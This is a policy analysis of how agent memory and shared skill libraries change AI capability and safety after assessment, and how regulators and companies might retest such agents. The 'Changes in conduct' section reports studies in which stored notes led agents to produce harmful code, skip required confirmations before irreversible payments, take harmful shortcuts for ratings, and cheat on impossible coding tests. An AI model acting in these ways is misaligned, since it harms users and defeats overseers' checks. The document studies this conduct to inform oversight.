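In *EpiCon*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) studied how well agents can use each other's experience. Each system first worked through 1,000 practice questions from eleven benchmarks, involving documents, charts, mathematics and images. Two small models, with 2 billion parameters each, managed the memory. One refined the lessons and the other organised them in a shared bank. The researchers then froze the bank and gave the agents one attempt at each new question from the same benchmarks. The memory models had themselves been trained, but the weights of the models answering the questions never changed.

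Four combinations of model and harness improved by 1.7 to 4.9 points on average when they used banks built from their own practice. Zeng and colleagues also tested whether a bank built by Qwen3.8-27B in the Codex harness would help other systems. It raised Gemma4-31B's score in the same harness by 3.2 points and Qwen3.8-27B's score in a different harness by 4.2. Judging by the published scores, these two systems gained 4.2 and 3.0 points from their own banks, so the transferred bank helped about as much. A fixed bank also raised the average score of GPT-5.6 Luna, a stronger model, by about 3.5 points across four benchmarks.

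These gains are modest. If a tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points, as in the earlier example of compute-equivalent gain, 4.2 points is worth about 2.6 times the compute. That would matter for a model just below the threshold, but it wouldn't bring a much smaller one close to the frontier. Some individual scores changed more than the average. In the different harness, Qwen's score on mathematics problems with pictures rose from 42.2 to 56.0, while two of its other scores fell slightly. *EpiCon* mainly tests sharing between models of similar size, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma4-31B, so it doesn't show how much a weak model could gain from a much stronger one's bank.

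In another test, one harness built a bank, a second harness added lessons from 1,000 further questions, and the first then used the enlarged bank. The first harness's average score rose by 2.1 points, and by 3.2 when the two swapped roles. Some of that improvement may have come from doubling the number of practice questions. The added lessons could also lower scores, as when Codex fell from 63.4 to 58.9 on one document benchmark.

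Even a modest gain can matter if it spreads widely, and a library costs almost nothing to copy. It usually consists of text and short programs, so anyone who has it can share it or post it online. A frontier model's weights are harder to obtain if the developer keeps them on its own servers, and running them takes expensive hardware. Building a good library may be expensive, but only one group has to do it. Operators of models above the threshold can use the same library, so copying it raises the capability of many agents without necessarily changing how they rank.

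### Missed models and changed models

A regulator could miss a dangerous agent because the model inside it is below the threshold. It could also regulate a model, accept the developer's assessment, and then fail to notice that memory has made agents using that model much more capable. The evidence for the second problem is stronger.

A small model below the compute thresholds could rival frontier models only if a library improved it across many kinds of work. The studies show such improvement only on narrow sets of tasks. With good skills, small models can catch up on repetitive work, but they usually remain well behind on varied work. None of the tests of borrowed libraries described here measured a dangerous capability.

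Some harmful work is repetitive, though. Running one kind of attack against thousands of similar servers is probably closer to the household tasks than to the web tasks, and a small model with an expert's library might do it well. A general compute threshold is poorly suited to catching such specialised dangers, whether or not the model has memory. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and look partly to other regulation to address them.

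A covered model's performance can change after assessment. Microsoft's skill files raised GPT-5.5's average score on six benchmarks by more than 23 points, and GPT-5.4 improved by almost 14 points on spreadsheet tasks with a skill adapted for a weaker model. A developer that tested either model before those files existed could easily have underestimated how well it would later perform on such tasks.

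The first-filter defence doesn't solve this problem, and neither does a lower threshold, because the model has already been selected for evaluation. Heim and Koessler want evaluations to include improvements made after training, and they recommend repeating them periodically and for each new family of models. But an agent can fill its notebook without anyone releasing a new version of the model, and the training compute total stays the same. A regulator therefore can't use that total to tell when another evaluation is due.

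## Testing the agent together with its memory

The most direct substitute for a FLOP count is to test the agent with its memory included. A test of a freshly started agent leaves out whatever it would learn later. In the earlier invented example, a tester who starts a new copy of the claims agent each time will keep measuring 20% on the CMS1500, even after a note has raised the working agent's score to 88%.

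*MemGuard* (2026), a study of a memory system of the same name, found that the benefit of memory grew over time. Agents with memory kept adding to it throughout each series of tasks, without a reset, and the researchers computed average performance at five checkpoints. An agent using ReasoningBank only gradually overtook an agent without memory, and MemGuard's lead became clearer at the later checkpoints, especially on web tasks. A test that stopped at the first checkpoint would have missed much of the difference. The averages also include all earlier tasks, so they lag behind what the agent can do by the end.

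Memory doesn't always help more as it grows. Agents using two of the memory systems compared with Hippo eventually did worse than an agent without memory. Testers therefore need to measure the agent at several points, rather than only early or only late.

### Designing the test

Watching an agent over several months doesn't isolate the effect of its memory, because its tasks change too. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from a mailbox at Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. The agent's safety violations accumulated over time, but so did those of an agent without memory. The emails became more numerous and more sensitive as the company neared collapse.

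The researchers kept the test fixed and varied only the memory. They cleared the agent's memory, replayed the first 200 interactions to rebuild it, and gave the agent a set of test questions. Then they cleared it again, replayed the first 400, and asked the same questions, and so on. The memory was read-only during the test, and an agent with no memory answered the same questions for comparison.

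Al-Tawaha and colleagues used this design to study safety, but it would work for capability as well. A full test could have these steps:

1. Test the agent with an empty memory, as a reset control.
2. Test it with a skill library that experts have written and refined for this model.
3. Let it work through a set number of practice tasks and write its own notes, and test copies of its memory at intervals.
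4. Repeat the reset control at each interval.
5. Report the results on seen and held-out tasks separately.
6. Decide before any of this how large a rise will call for a new full assessment.

The expert library gives an early estimate of what the agent might eventually learn. The agent or its users may later find something better, so the estimate isn't an upper limit. The experts have to adapt the library to the model, because a skill that helps a strong model can make a weaker one perform worse.

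Memory is read-only during the test because if the agent could save notes on the held-out tasks, those tasks would no longer be new to it the next time. The agent should still be able to take temporary notes within a task, since they can help a great deal on long tasks. The harness deletes these notes after the task.

Repeating the reset control shows whether anything besides the memory has changed, since the developer may well update the harness or the tools over six months. Qiu proposes a similar rule for attributing gains: vary the investment in memory and other context while holding training and the compute spent on each decision fixed. Qiu also wants each result to be reported with the amount of text the model received, the number of searches it made, and the age of the stored information.

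A further control would be to give the agent notes from unrelated work, because such notes sometimes helped about as much as relevant ones in the energy research experiments.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer wants to know how well its model can find security flaws in web servers. The tester prepares 200 test tasks with kinds of flaw that also appear in the practice tasks, and 200 with kinds that don't. Every test task uses a new server, so the agent can't copy an old answer. All the scores are invented:

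| Memory during the test | Seen kinds of flaw | Held-out kinds of flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 30% | 28% |
| Expert library | 58% | 35% |
| Own notes after 200 practice tasks | 44% | 29% |
| Own notes after 1,000 practice tasks | 63% | 32% |
| Empty, repeated at the time of the 1,000-task test | 33% | 30% |

On seen kinds of flaw, the agent's score rose from 30% to 63%. When the control was repeated, its score rose by 3 points because the developer had improved the harness in the meantime, so memory accounts for 30 of the agent's 33 points. On held-out kinds, memory accounts for only 2 points.

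With 200 tasks per score, the difference between two scores has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points if the tester treats them as independent samples. The 30-point gain is clearly real, but the 2-point gain could easily be chance. Measuring the smaller gain to within 2 points would take about 4,300 tasks per score.

Suppose the developer has promised a new full assessment if the agent's score rises 15 points on seen kinds, or 10 on held-out kinds, above the score its last assessment relied on. If that assessment used an empty memory, the score has risen 14 points after 200 tasks, just under the limit, and is far over the limit after 1,000. If the assessment relied on the expert library's 58%, the rise is only 5 points, and the developer doesn't need a new assessment because the last one already allowed for most of the gain.

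The limit for held-out kinds is lower because a rise there would suggest a broader ability. It can't be much lower, because chance variation alone would exceed a 5-point limit about one time in seven, and more often if the developer tested repeatedly.

### Changes in conduct

Memory can also change how an agent behaves, including whether it refuses harmful requests and whether it checks before taking irreversible actions. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this with SE-Agent, a coding agent that condenses its past attempts into strategies. (This is not the team that built MassiveDS.) The agent used Qwen3-Coder-480B, whose weights didn't change in this experiment.

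The agent went through a set of ordinary software repairs three times and wrote down strategies. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context:

| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Refused the request | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Produced working harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% |

The strategies came from repairing software, not from harmful requests. The experiment had no control with neutral text of the same length, so it doesn't show whether the strategies' content mattered or whether any long stretch of coding notes would have had the same effect.

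In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote histories in which agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance had earned good ratings by taking a shortcut. They tested seven models on 40 cases. No model acted unsafely without the histories, but with them GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each took the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases. One medical agent told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. The researchers wrote the histories to elicit such mistakes, so the rates don't show how often the mistakes happen in ordinary use.

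The change can also be sudden. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, the agent's behaviour stayed stable until about round 60 and then got much worse. Shortly before the decline, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. This was one simulation with ten test questions at each check, but it suggests that a test at round 50 might not predict behaviour at round 60.

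Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules helped somewhat. SE-Agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, found similar problems in newer models working from notes they had written themselves. In one experiment, an agent did a minor coding chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file, and the user told it to stop asking for confirmation. The agent wrote a note about this, then received the note in a new session along with a high-stakes task, such as changing where a large payment would go.

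Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in under 1% of cases. With notes, the rate was 66% to 81% for Sonnet 4.6 and 35% to 58% for Opus 4.7, depending on the task set. The harness loaded the note every time, whereas a real system might not retrieve a note about file deletion for a payment task.

These effects spread further than gains in skill usually do. The notes came only from coding chores, but when tasks called for the user's confirmation, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 79% of everyday tasks and 81% of coding tasks. In Continual-ARC, by contrast, notes gave no measurable help on new rules. The results presumably differ because a note like "don't ask for confirmation" can apply to almost any task, while a procedure for one kind of puzzle can't. Safety tests therefore need held-out tasks even if the agent's skills barely transfer.

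Liang and colleagues also tested how memory affects cheating. Agents spent ten sessions updating software tests that were actually out of date. The researchers then gave them ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. With its notes, Opus 4.8 cheated on 74% of tasks, up from 29%. Sonnet 4.6's rate rose by only 4 percentage points, and that of Fable 5, the strongest model, went from 18% to 19%. One model's result therefore does not reliably predict another's, even when the same company made both.

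Reading the notes can't replace testing the agent. A model judge rated 93% of a sample of the permission notes as broader than what the user had said, but the ratings did not consistently predict how often an agent acted unsafely. Agents also overgeneralised from raw transcripts, which contain no badly worded note for a reviewer to find.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues measured how the risk changes as memory grows. Their office assistants handled about 4,000 simulated requests at a medical practice and about as many at a university registrar. The researchers counted a violation only if the agent gave an unsafe answer with memory and a safe one without it, and the unsafe content could be traced to memory. One such violation is putting one patient's details into a reply to another.

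Violations reached roughly 30% to 50% of the test questions with memory designs that searched widely through old material, but mostly stayed between 10% and 20% with a design that kept only recent exchanges. The researchers had chosen questions that caused trouble in a trial run, but violations on randomly chosen questions followed the same upward trend at lower rates.

The researchers also tested agents that run on a user's computer and can reach stored passwords. Each agent's memory included a note describing a workflow that could expose a password. The researchers left that note unchanged and added up to 20,000 tokens of routine, unrelated developer work to the memory. Violations increased in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent pointed out the problem. So a harmless-looking note can become riskier as other material is added to the memory, and testing each note by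 itself would miss this.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act, and they may use other means instead, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code's safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The chairs who led the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15 such companies.

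Several provisions in the *Safety & Security Chapter* (Future of Life Institute's online copy) bear on memory, and the most relevant is Appendix 3.2, on elicitation. A provider's tests must "match the expected use context" of the model, for example by using equivalent tools and scaffolding (the harness). They must also match what likely misusers could get out of the model. If the provider plans to sell agents that keep notes for months, a test without notes hardly matches the expected use. However, the appendix doesn't mention memory by name, and a provider could argue that a notes tool with nothing saved in it is equivalent scaffolding.

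The chapter also requires lighter tests throughout the model's life, at trigger points that the provider chooses and justifies. It suggests basing these on, for example, time, training compute, inference compute, user access or "affordances", such as the tools a model can use. A provider could also choose to test again after the agent has completed a set number of tasks with memory.

The provider must do a full new assessment when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Examples include material changes in the model's capabilities or tendencies, in its access to tools, or in how people use it and build it into products. None of these requires a change in the weights. If the provider deliberately changes the model, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change, but an agent's notes usually grow without the provider deciding to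 change anything.

For its most capable models, a provider must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed, but a provider that never tests the model with memory could easily believe they haven't. Six months is also a long time for an agent that learns at work. At the claims agent's pace of 10,000 tasks a year, it would complete the 1,000 tasks in the invented example in about five weeks.

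The provider's report must list the foreseeable conditions under which its safety case would fail. A limit set in advance, such as a 15-point rise with memory, would fit well in that list. The provider must also leave a safety margin for improvements after the assessment and for tests that didn't bring out the model's full ability. The result with an expert library could help the provider set the size of that margin.

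### When companies test again

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, AI companies commit in their policies to test whether their models are approaching dangerous levels of capability. Some early policies set how often to test. Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a comprehensive assessment of a model if its effective compute (training compute adjusted for better training methods) was at least four times that of the last model assessed, or if six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated.

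OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

Companies don't normally count an agent's notes toward effective compute. If they counted notes at their compute-equivalent gain, the factor of about 23 in the earlier Memento-Skills example would exceed all three limits, but a gain close to 1 on unfamiliar work would exceed none. The time limits are more useful for memory because they apply wherever an improvement comes from, but a test after six months still misses the gain if the tester clears the agent's notes first.

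Later policies rely less on fixed multiples. OpenAI's April 2025 framework also applies to agents that substantially advance the frontier of capability and to significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, tests should equip models with suitable scaffolding to reflect the systems people are likely to build. A memory could fall under either framework's provisions, though neither sets a numerical threshold.

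Anthropic replaced its own approach in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes as a substantial update. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, describes its thresholds as abilities of "AI systems", such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. This wording fits an agent with memory better than a threshold set as a multiple of compute.

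One threshold concerns AI research. Anthropic would consider it met if AI progress doubled in speed and automated research were a plausible cause. This threshold depends on an observed result, so it would apply whether the research agents had improved through new weights or better notes. But Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a threshold has been passed. Instead, it publishes Risk Reports that assess its models' capabilities, the threats they pose and the protections in place at the time of publication. Those assessments may or may not include agents with months of notes, depending on how Anthropic carries them out.

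Most published evidence on elicitation concerns techniques other than memory. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' practices with Appendix 3.2 of the Code. It notes that, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic allowed flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and reported results over five attempts in some weapons-related tests. Extra tokens and attempts help a model with its current task, but they don't give it experience from earlier tasks. To show what memory adds, a system card (the report a company publishes on a model's tests) would have to state what the memory contained and how the same agent performed without it.

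### What the tests would miss

Many of the memories that matter are private. An insurer's notes may contain medical details and trade secrets, and the model's provider may have no right to read them. The Code requires providers to monitor their models within their own AI systems, which should include an agent service like Anthropic's. But if the insurer runs its own harness and keeps the notes on its own servers, the provider may not know the notes exist. The insurer could run a standard test on a copy of the memory and report only the scores, but this would require its cooperation, which a criminal group wouldn't give.

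Testing the agent with its memory takes little computation. In the invented example, 1,000 practice tasks and 2,000 test tasks at 100,000 tokens each, with a model of 10^11 parameters, would take about 6 × 10^19 FLOP by the 2N rule, or 0.0006% of the EU threshold. Time is a bigger problem, because the agent has to do the practice tasks in order for each to build on the last. At 20 minutes per task, 1,000 tasks take two weeks nonstop. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so practice alone could take half of that time. The expert library is also expensive to write, and one on a subject like hacking would be dangerous if it leaked.

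A test can also leave out tasks that recur, which gives memory little chance to improve the results. The tester has to guess which tasks will recur in real use, and users may give the agent a repetitive job that the tester didn't anticipate. So a finding of no gain from memory applies only to the kinds of task in the test.

Finally, test results go out of date. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes that each piece of test evidence name the exact set-up it applies to, including the memory, and carry an expiry date. A change to the set-up would then invalidate only the evidence that depends on the changed part. If the insurer gave its claims agent new notes on dental forms, it would need to repeat the tests of how the agent files claims, but a test showing that the payment system blocks large transfers would still be valid.

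But an agent's memory changes after almost every task, so evidence tied to its exact contents could be out of date within minutes. Testers would have to let a result stand through a set amount of change, such as 500 new tasks. The sudden shift after a single refund in Shao and colleagues' simulation suggests that no such allowance would be entirely safe. Srivastava presents the scheme as an unvalidated proposal.

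## Triggers based on changes, use or the company

A full test of an agent with its memory can take weeks, and the memory may change after every task. A regulator therefore needs either an easily checked signal that a test is due or a rule that applies all the time. The trigger could be a change to the system, the size of its memory, the way people use it, or the size of the company that makes it.

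A good trigger fires when memory makes an agent more capable, and only then, because companies soon learn to ignore a trigger that fires constantly. Outsiders can check it, and it requires little money and little disclosure of private information. Training compute meets the other conditions, but it doesn't track capability gained from memory.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act already has a trigger based on change in its rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These rules are separate from those for general-purpose models. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight.

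A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the same customer keeps using it. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an official copy of the Act's definitions, defines such a modification as a change after release that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

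Memory fits this wording better than it fits the compute threshold, because the definition covers changes to the whole AI system. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", and an agent does this when it follows a new note. The Act's definition of training data refers to "learnable parameters", so the drafters had a term for weights but didn't use it here. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) also lists new data sources, external tools and agent scaffolding among the changes that can alter a system's risks. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

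One of Schnurr's examples is a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses videos. These changes are probably a substantial modification unless the original assessment anticipated them. The answer is less clear if the retailer only adjusts the scoring and lowers the shortlist cut-off, using settings the vendor provides. The risks may change even though the code and training data stay the same.

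An agent's notes would often raise the same difficulty. Suppose the hiring tool is an agent with memory, and a recruiter rejects several applicants who have taken career breaks. The agent notes that this employer prefers unbroken work histories and starts to rank some parents lower. Its purpose and weights have not changed, but it may no longer meet the Act's requirements.

The trigger is less useful as a signal of growing capability. For example, a note on how to read an unusual CV format makes the hiring agent better at its job without making it less compliant. Schnurr interprets the AI Act using the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, under which the test is whether a change creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. By that standard, an agent could become much better at its approved job without needing a new assessment. That may be reasonable for a hiring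 tool. For an agent that finds security flaws, greater skill is itself a risk, but that use probably isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Neither is the claims agent's, since the list's entry on health insurance covers risk assessment and pricing, not filing claims.

Memory also grows in small steps. The final definition refers to "a change", so a provider could argue that no single note is a substantial modification, even after the agent has written thousands. A European Parliament draft, reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, covered "a modification or a series of modifications". Schnurr suggests periodically reviewing whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification, but acknowledges this would increase compliance costs.

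General-purpose agents have no conformity assessment to compare a change against. Schnurr describes a company that gives all its employees a general assistant. Personnel staff use it to summarise CVs, and some also use it to compare candidates. If the assistant remembered how these staff liked to compare candidates, it could gradually become a screening tool without anyone deciding to deploy one.

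Providers of most kinds of high-risk system on the Act's list, including hiring tools, assess their own systems without an outside body, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. National authorities can investigate later. Some details may have changed, because the Digital Omnibus amended this article and the Commission's online copy doesn't yet show the new wording.

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in compliance costs for certain high-risk systems. A reassessment should cost less, because the Blue Guide doesn't require a provider to repeat tests on parts of a product that a change doesn't affect. But it can be hard to tell which parts a change to memory affects, since a note about career breaks, for example, could affect every ranking the agent makes.

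### Approving learning in advance

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The provider of the hiring tool could declare at that assessment that the tool will take notes and specify what those notes may change. According to Schnurr, the learning must then stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

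US law has a more detailed version of this idea for medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review a significant change to a device. Since December 2022, a statute has allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" for a device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application. The FDA's December 2024 guidance on such plans for AI software recommends three parts:

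- A description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- A modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, and what results the change must achieve.
- An impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks.

One of the first devices with such a plan was Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, before the statute existed. In a 2021 action plan on AI in medical devices, the agency highlighted the manufacturer's use of a change control plan to cover future modifications.

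A manufacturer usually decides when to release an update, but an agent may write notes after every task. The FDA's guidance allows automatic changes, and changes that differ between sites, if the plan specifies them. A memory that grows separately in each hospital or insurance office would need both kinds of change to be allowed.

A plan for the hiring agent might let it write notes about document formats and the skills each job needs, but not about applicants' personal circumstances. After every 500 applications (all numbers here are invented), the provider would run a fixed test of the agent with its current notes. The agent's rankings would have to agree with experts' rankings at least 85% of the time. The test would also include 500 pairs of applications that are identical except that one has a two-year career break, and the shortlisting rates for the two groups could differ by no more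 than 3 percentage points.

After 1,500 applications, agreement with the experts has risen from 86% to 92%, but the gap between the two groups has grown from 1 point to 9. The provider must now restore an earlier version of the memory or seek a new assessment. The rise in agreement triggers nothing because the plan sets no upper limit on the agent's skill. If greater skill were the concern, as with an agent that finds security flaws, the plan would also need one.

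A provider has an incentive to write a broad plan, because changes covered by the plan don't require a new assessment. For this reason, Schnurr calls the scope of the initial assessment a strategic choice. A plan that allowed an agent to "learn from user feedback" would cover almost any change. The exception is only as strict as the limits in the plan, and for most listed systems the provider sets and assesses those limits itself.

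A change to one system can also follow that system's plan and still make another system perform worse. Schnurr describes a hypothetical hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. The maker of the risk system recalibrates it on newer patients, as its plan allows. The alarm system then receives estimates that differ from those its maker tested it on, and it may perform worse even though it has not changed. Agents that read each other's notes could affect one another in the same way.

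### Logs and rollback

A trigger based on change works only if somebody can find out what changed. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify situations that may result in a substantial modification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, an unofficial copy of the provision. The duty begins on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. Article 12 doesn't mention notes, but a note that changes how an agent ranks applicants seems a clear example of a relevant event.

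Research on agents with lasting memory has paid much more attention to building up memory than to undoing mistakes. *Always-On Agents* classified 435 works by the operations they deal with:

| Operation | Works, out of 435 |
|---|---|
| Retrieving stored material | 269 |
| Writing it | 200 |
| Auditing how the agent used it | 88 |
| Forgetting | 66 |
| Rolling back | 27 |

None of the works reports how often recovery from corrupted memory succeeds or what resources it requires. The researchers describe the counts as estimates for their collection, not a census of the field. But many of their searches specifically targeted work on rollback, deletion and permissions, so the choice of searches probably doesn't explain the shortage. The share of works that deal with forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026, but the share dealing with rollback was still under 10%.

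Rollback can mean three different things. Suppose the claims agent wrongly notes on 3 March that a certain clinic's bills leave out tax, and adds tax to 140 payments before a clerk notices on 20 March. Restoring the notes to their state on 2 March is easy if the harness keeps old versions. Stopping a half-finished batch of claims and reversing the completed steps is harder. Recovering the money the insurer has overpaid may require letters to the clinic, and no software can guarantee that the clinic will return it. *Always-On Agents* includes all three kinds of rollback in its count of 27, and notes that the last kind is rarer still.

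To correct the 140 payments, the insurer first has to find them. This would require records like these:

| Record | In the claims example | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The note's wording before and after each edit | Restoring the correct text |
| Provenance | The session and bill that gave rise to the note | Finding other notes with the same error |
| Authority | The clerk who approved the rule, and whether the approval is still valid | Stopping the agent from relying on a lapsed permission |
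| Scope | Bills from this clinic only | Keeping the rule away from other clinics |
| Use | The 140 payments for which the agent read the note | Correcting those payments |
| Set-up | The versions of the model and harness, and the search settings | Repeating the agent's behaviour in a test |

Every row except the last follows from the survey's account of what an agent's memory should include. The set-up also matters, because the same note can work differently with another model or search rule.

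Commercial products supply some of these records. Claude's memory product keeps a log and version history that record each note's wording and origin. Anthropic also lets developers make a store read-only for some agents while others can write to it. Since the memories are files that the agent opens with ordinary commands, a full transcript of each session should also show which notes the agent read. An investigator would then have to match those transcripts to the payments.

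Developers can also redact content from the history, and may have to if, for example, a note contains a patient's diagnosis. But redaction could remove evidence, so a log meant to satisfy a regulator would need to record that somebody removed an entry, and when.

Deleting a note doesn't necessarily delete what the agent learned from it. If the harness has merged the note about tax into a general summary of billing rules, the error remains in the summary. *Always-On Agents* argues that deletion should extend to every summary, index and copy derived from a note, which is possible only if the system keeps track of them. Consolidation makes this harder because a good summary leaves out detail, and the source of each statement is easy to drop.

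A memory log would make a poor trigger by itself because it records every corrected spelling mistake along with every useful note. It is more useful as evidence, since a tester can use it to see how much has changed since the last assessment and which notes to examine. It is also one of the most intrusive options, because an inspector would have to read private notes and transcripts.

### Why counting notes misleads

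The size of a memory is a poor guide to what it adds, which weakens the case for a limit such as 1,000 notes or 10 megabytes. When two models played Pokémon, the one with 413 files had made less progress than the one with 10. A size limit might still be simpler, because notes are easy to count and a company can report the total without revealing what they contain.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) suggests four checks on whether experience has had any effect: whether the system preserved it, whether the agent can find it, whether the agent uses it, and whether using it changes the result. A file count covers only the first. As a store grows, an old note can drop so far down the search results that the agent never sees it again, which the paper calls "functional forgetting". The agent may therefore get worse even as the file count rises.

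An agent that merges 200 observations into five tested rules makes its store of notes smaller and probably more useful. This would help a company stay under a limit on the number of notes, but so would putting everything into one long file. A limit on bytes is harder to get around that way, but under it a year of unread logs would count as a large gain and a one-line rule about the CMS1500 as almost nothing.

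A library's size is also a poor measure of borrowed skills. A company can change its agent's abilities by replacing a mediocre library with an expert's library of the same length.

A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the store's contents, would be more informative. An inspector could compare it with the fingerprint from the last test to confirm that the notes are unchanged without reading them, though a different fingerprint would show only that something had changed. This could spare a company a repeat test when the notes are fixed, as with a finished skill library, but the fingerprint of an agent that learns on the job would change almost daily.

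### Users, autonomy and tools

The number of users shows how many people a mistake could affect. It is one of the criteria the European Commission can consider when designating a model as posing systemic risk, and a company can report it without revealing anything about individuals. But the number depends on sales rather than on what agents learn. An insurer's agent could become much more capable in a year with no new users, while a chatbot without memory could gain ten million. User numbers are relevant to memory mainly when a provider pools lessons from many customers, because each useful or harmful note can then reach all of them.

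Autonomy, the extent to which an agent acts without human approval, is a more relevant trigger because memory can change it. In *The Memory Trap*, agents recorded a request to stop asking for confirmation and then skipped necessary checks. A regulator could examine the permissions that the harness grants and the share of important actions the agent takes without asking. Permissions are easy to inspect, but they stay the same when the agent merely stops asking. The share of unapproved actions would rise, but measuring it requires detailed logs and an agreed definition of an important action.

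Tool access is the easiest of these to define, because the harness either lets the claims agent make payments or it doesn't. An auditor can read the list of tools and see when someone adds one, with little risk to privacy. Notes don't normally change the list, so an auditor can't use it to tell whether an agent has become better with the tools it already has. But the list does limit what memory can lead to, since a claims agent without access to the payment system can't move money, whatever it has learned.

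Skill libraries complicate rules on tool access, because a stored skill may include a program. An agent that can run code and connect to the internet can write a script that does the work of a new tool, without any change to its official list of tools. A rule on tool access would therefore have to treat the ability to run self-written code as a powerful tool from the start. *Beyond Training* notes that Anthropic documents a procedure for reviewing agent skills, in which developers validate a skill, try it in an isolated environment and can roll it back. A regulator could require such a review for any skill that includes code.

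Autonomy and tools also raise a legal problem in the EU. A company that changes a general-purpose system's purpose to a high-risk one becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Schnurr points out that this rule assumes someone decided to change the purpose. An agent that can plan and access a company's files might start ranking job candidates as one step in a larger task, and it is unclear under the rule who would be responsible.

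### Run-time compute and other measures during use

A regulator could also count run-time compute, which providers already measure to bill their customers. But the total is the same whether or not an agent keeps what it learns, as the comparison of two claims agents showed. It may even fall as performance improves. A customer quoted by Anthropic reports fewer errors and 27% lower costs with memory. A trigger based on rising compute would have missed this improvement, and one based on falling cost per task would also respond to price cuts and more efficient models.

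Run-time compute is one of many things that can be measured or controlled while people use a model. In *Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, Samar Ansari of the University of Chester lists twenty mechanisms and rates how ready each is. Six monitor what a system is doing, seven help verify that the information is true, and seven restrict what the system can do. Ansari based the ratings mainly on product documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

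| Purpose | Currently deployable | Not yet deployable |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Token counts for each request; separate counts for reasoning and cached text; the region that served a request; customer identity and request tracing | Near-term: identifying the type of work from which parts of a model are active. Speculative: energy and cost per request |
| Verification | Signed tool calls and reasoning; reports of capability tests; logs of retrieved documents and citations; access to the model's reasoning | Near-term: proof that a model ran in protected hardware. Needs research: mathematical proof that a given model produced an output; a hardware certificate for each output |
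| Enforcement | Access control for each customer; output filters; limits by region; rate limits; rules on an agent's actions; tool authorisation and isolation; an off-switch | None |

Ansari rates fifteen of the twenty mechanisms "currently deployable", two near-term (about two to three years), two as needing research (about five to ten years) and one speculative. "Currently deployable" means only that a major provider sells the underlying technology, not that it is reliable enough for a regulator. Reports of capability tests, for example, have this rating even though they depend entirely on the developer's honesty. A second rater checked seven of the mechanisms, agreed with Ansari on five, and rated the other two, signed tool calls and access to reasoning, one step less ready.

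None of the twenty directly measures how much memory has improved an agent, but several would help investigate it. Logs of retrieved documents show what the system found and what it passed to the model, so they could reveal that an agent had begun to rely on a new set of notes. However, the providers' versions of these logs aren't protected from being altered later, and the model itself writes the citations. Rules on an agent's actions can require approval for a payment regardless of what the agent's notes contain. Rate limits might also slow learning, because an agent that makes fewer requests completes fewer tasks to learn from.

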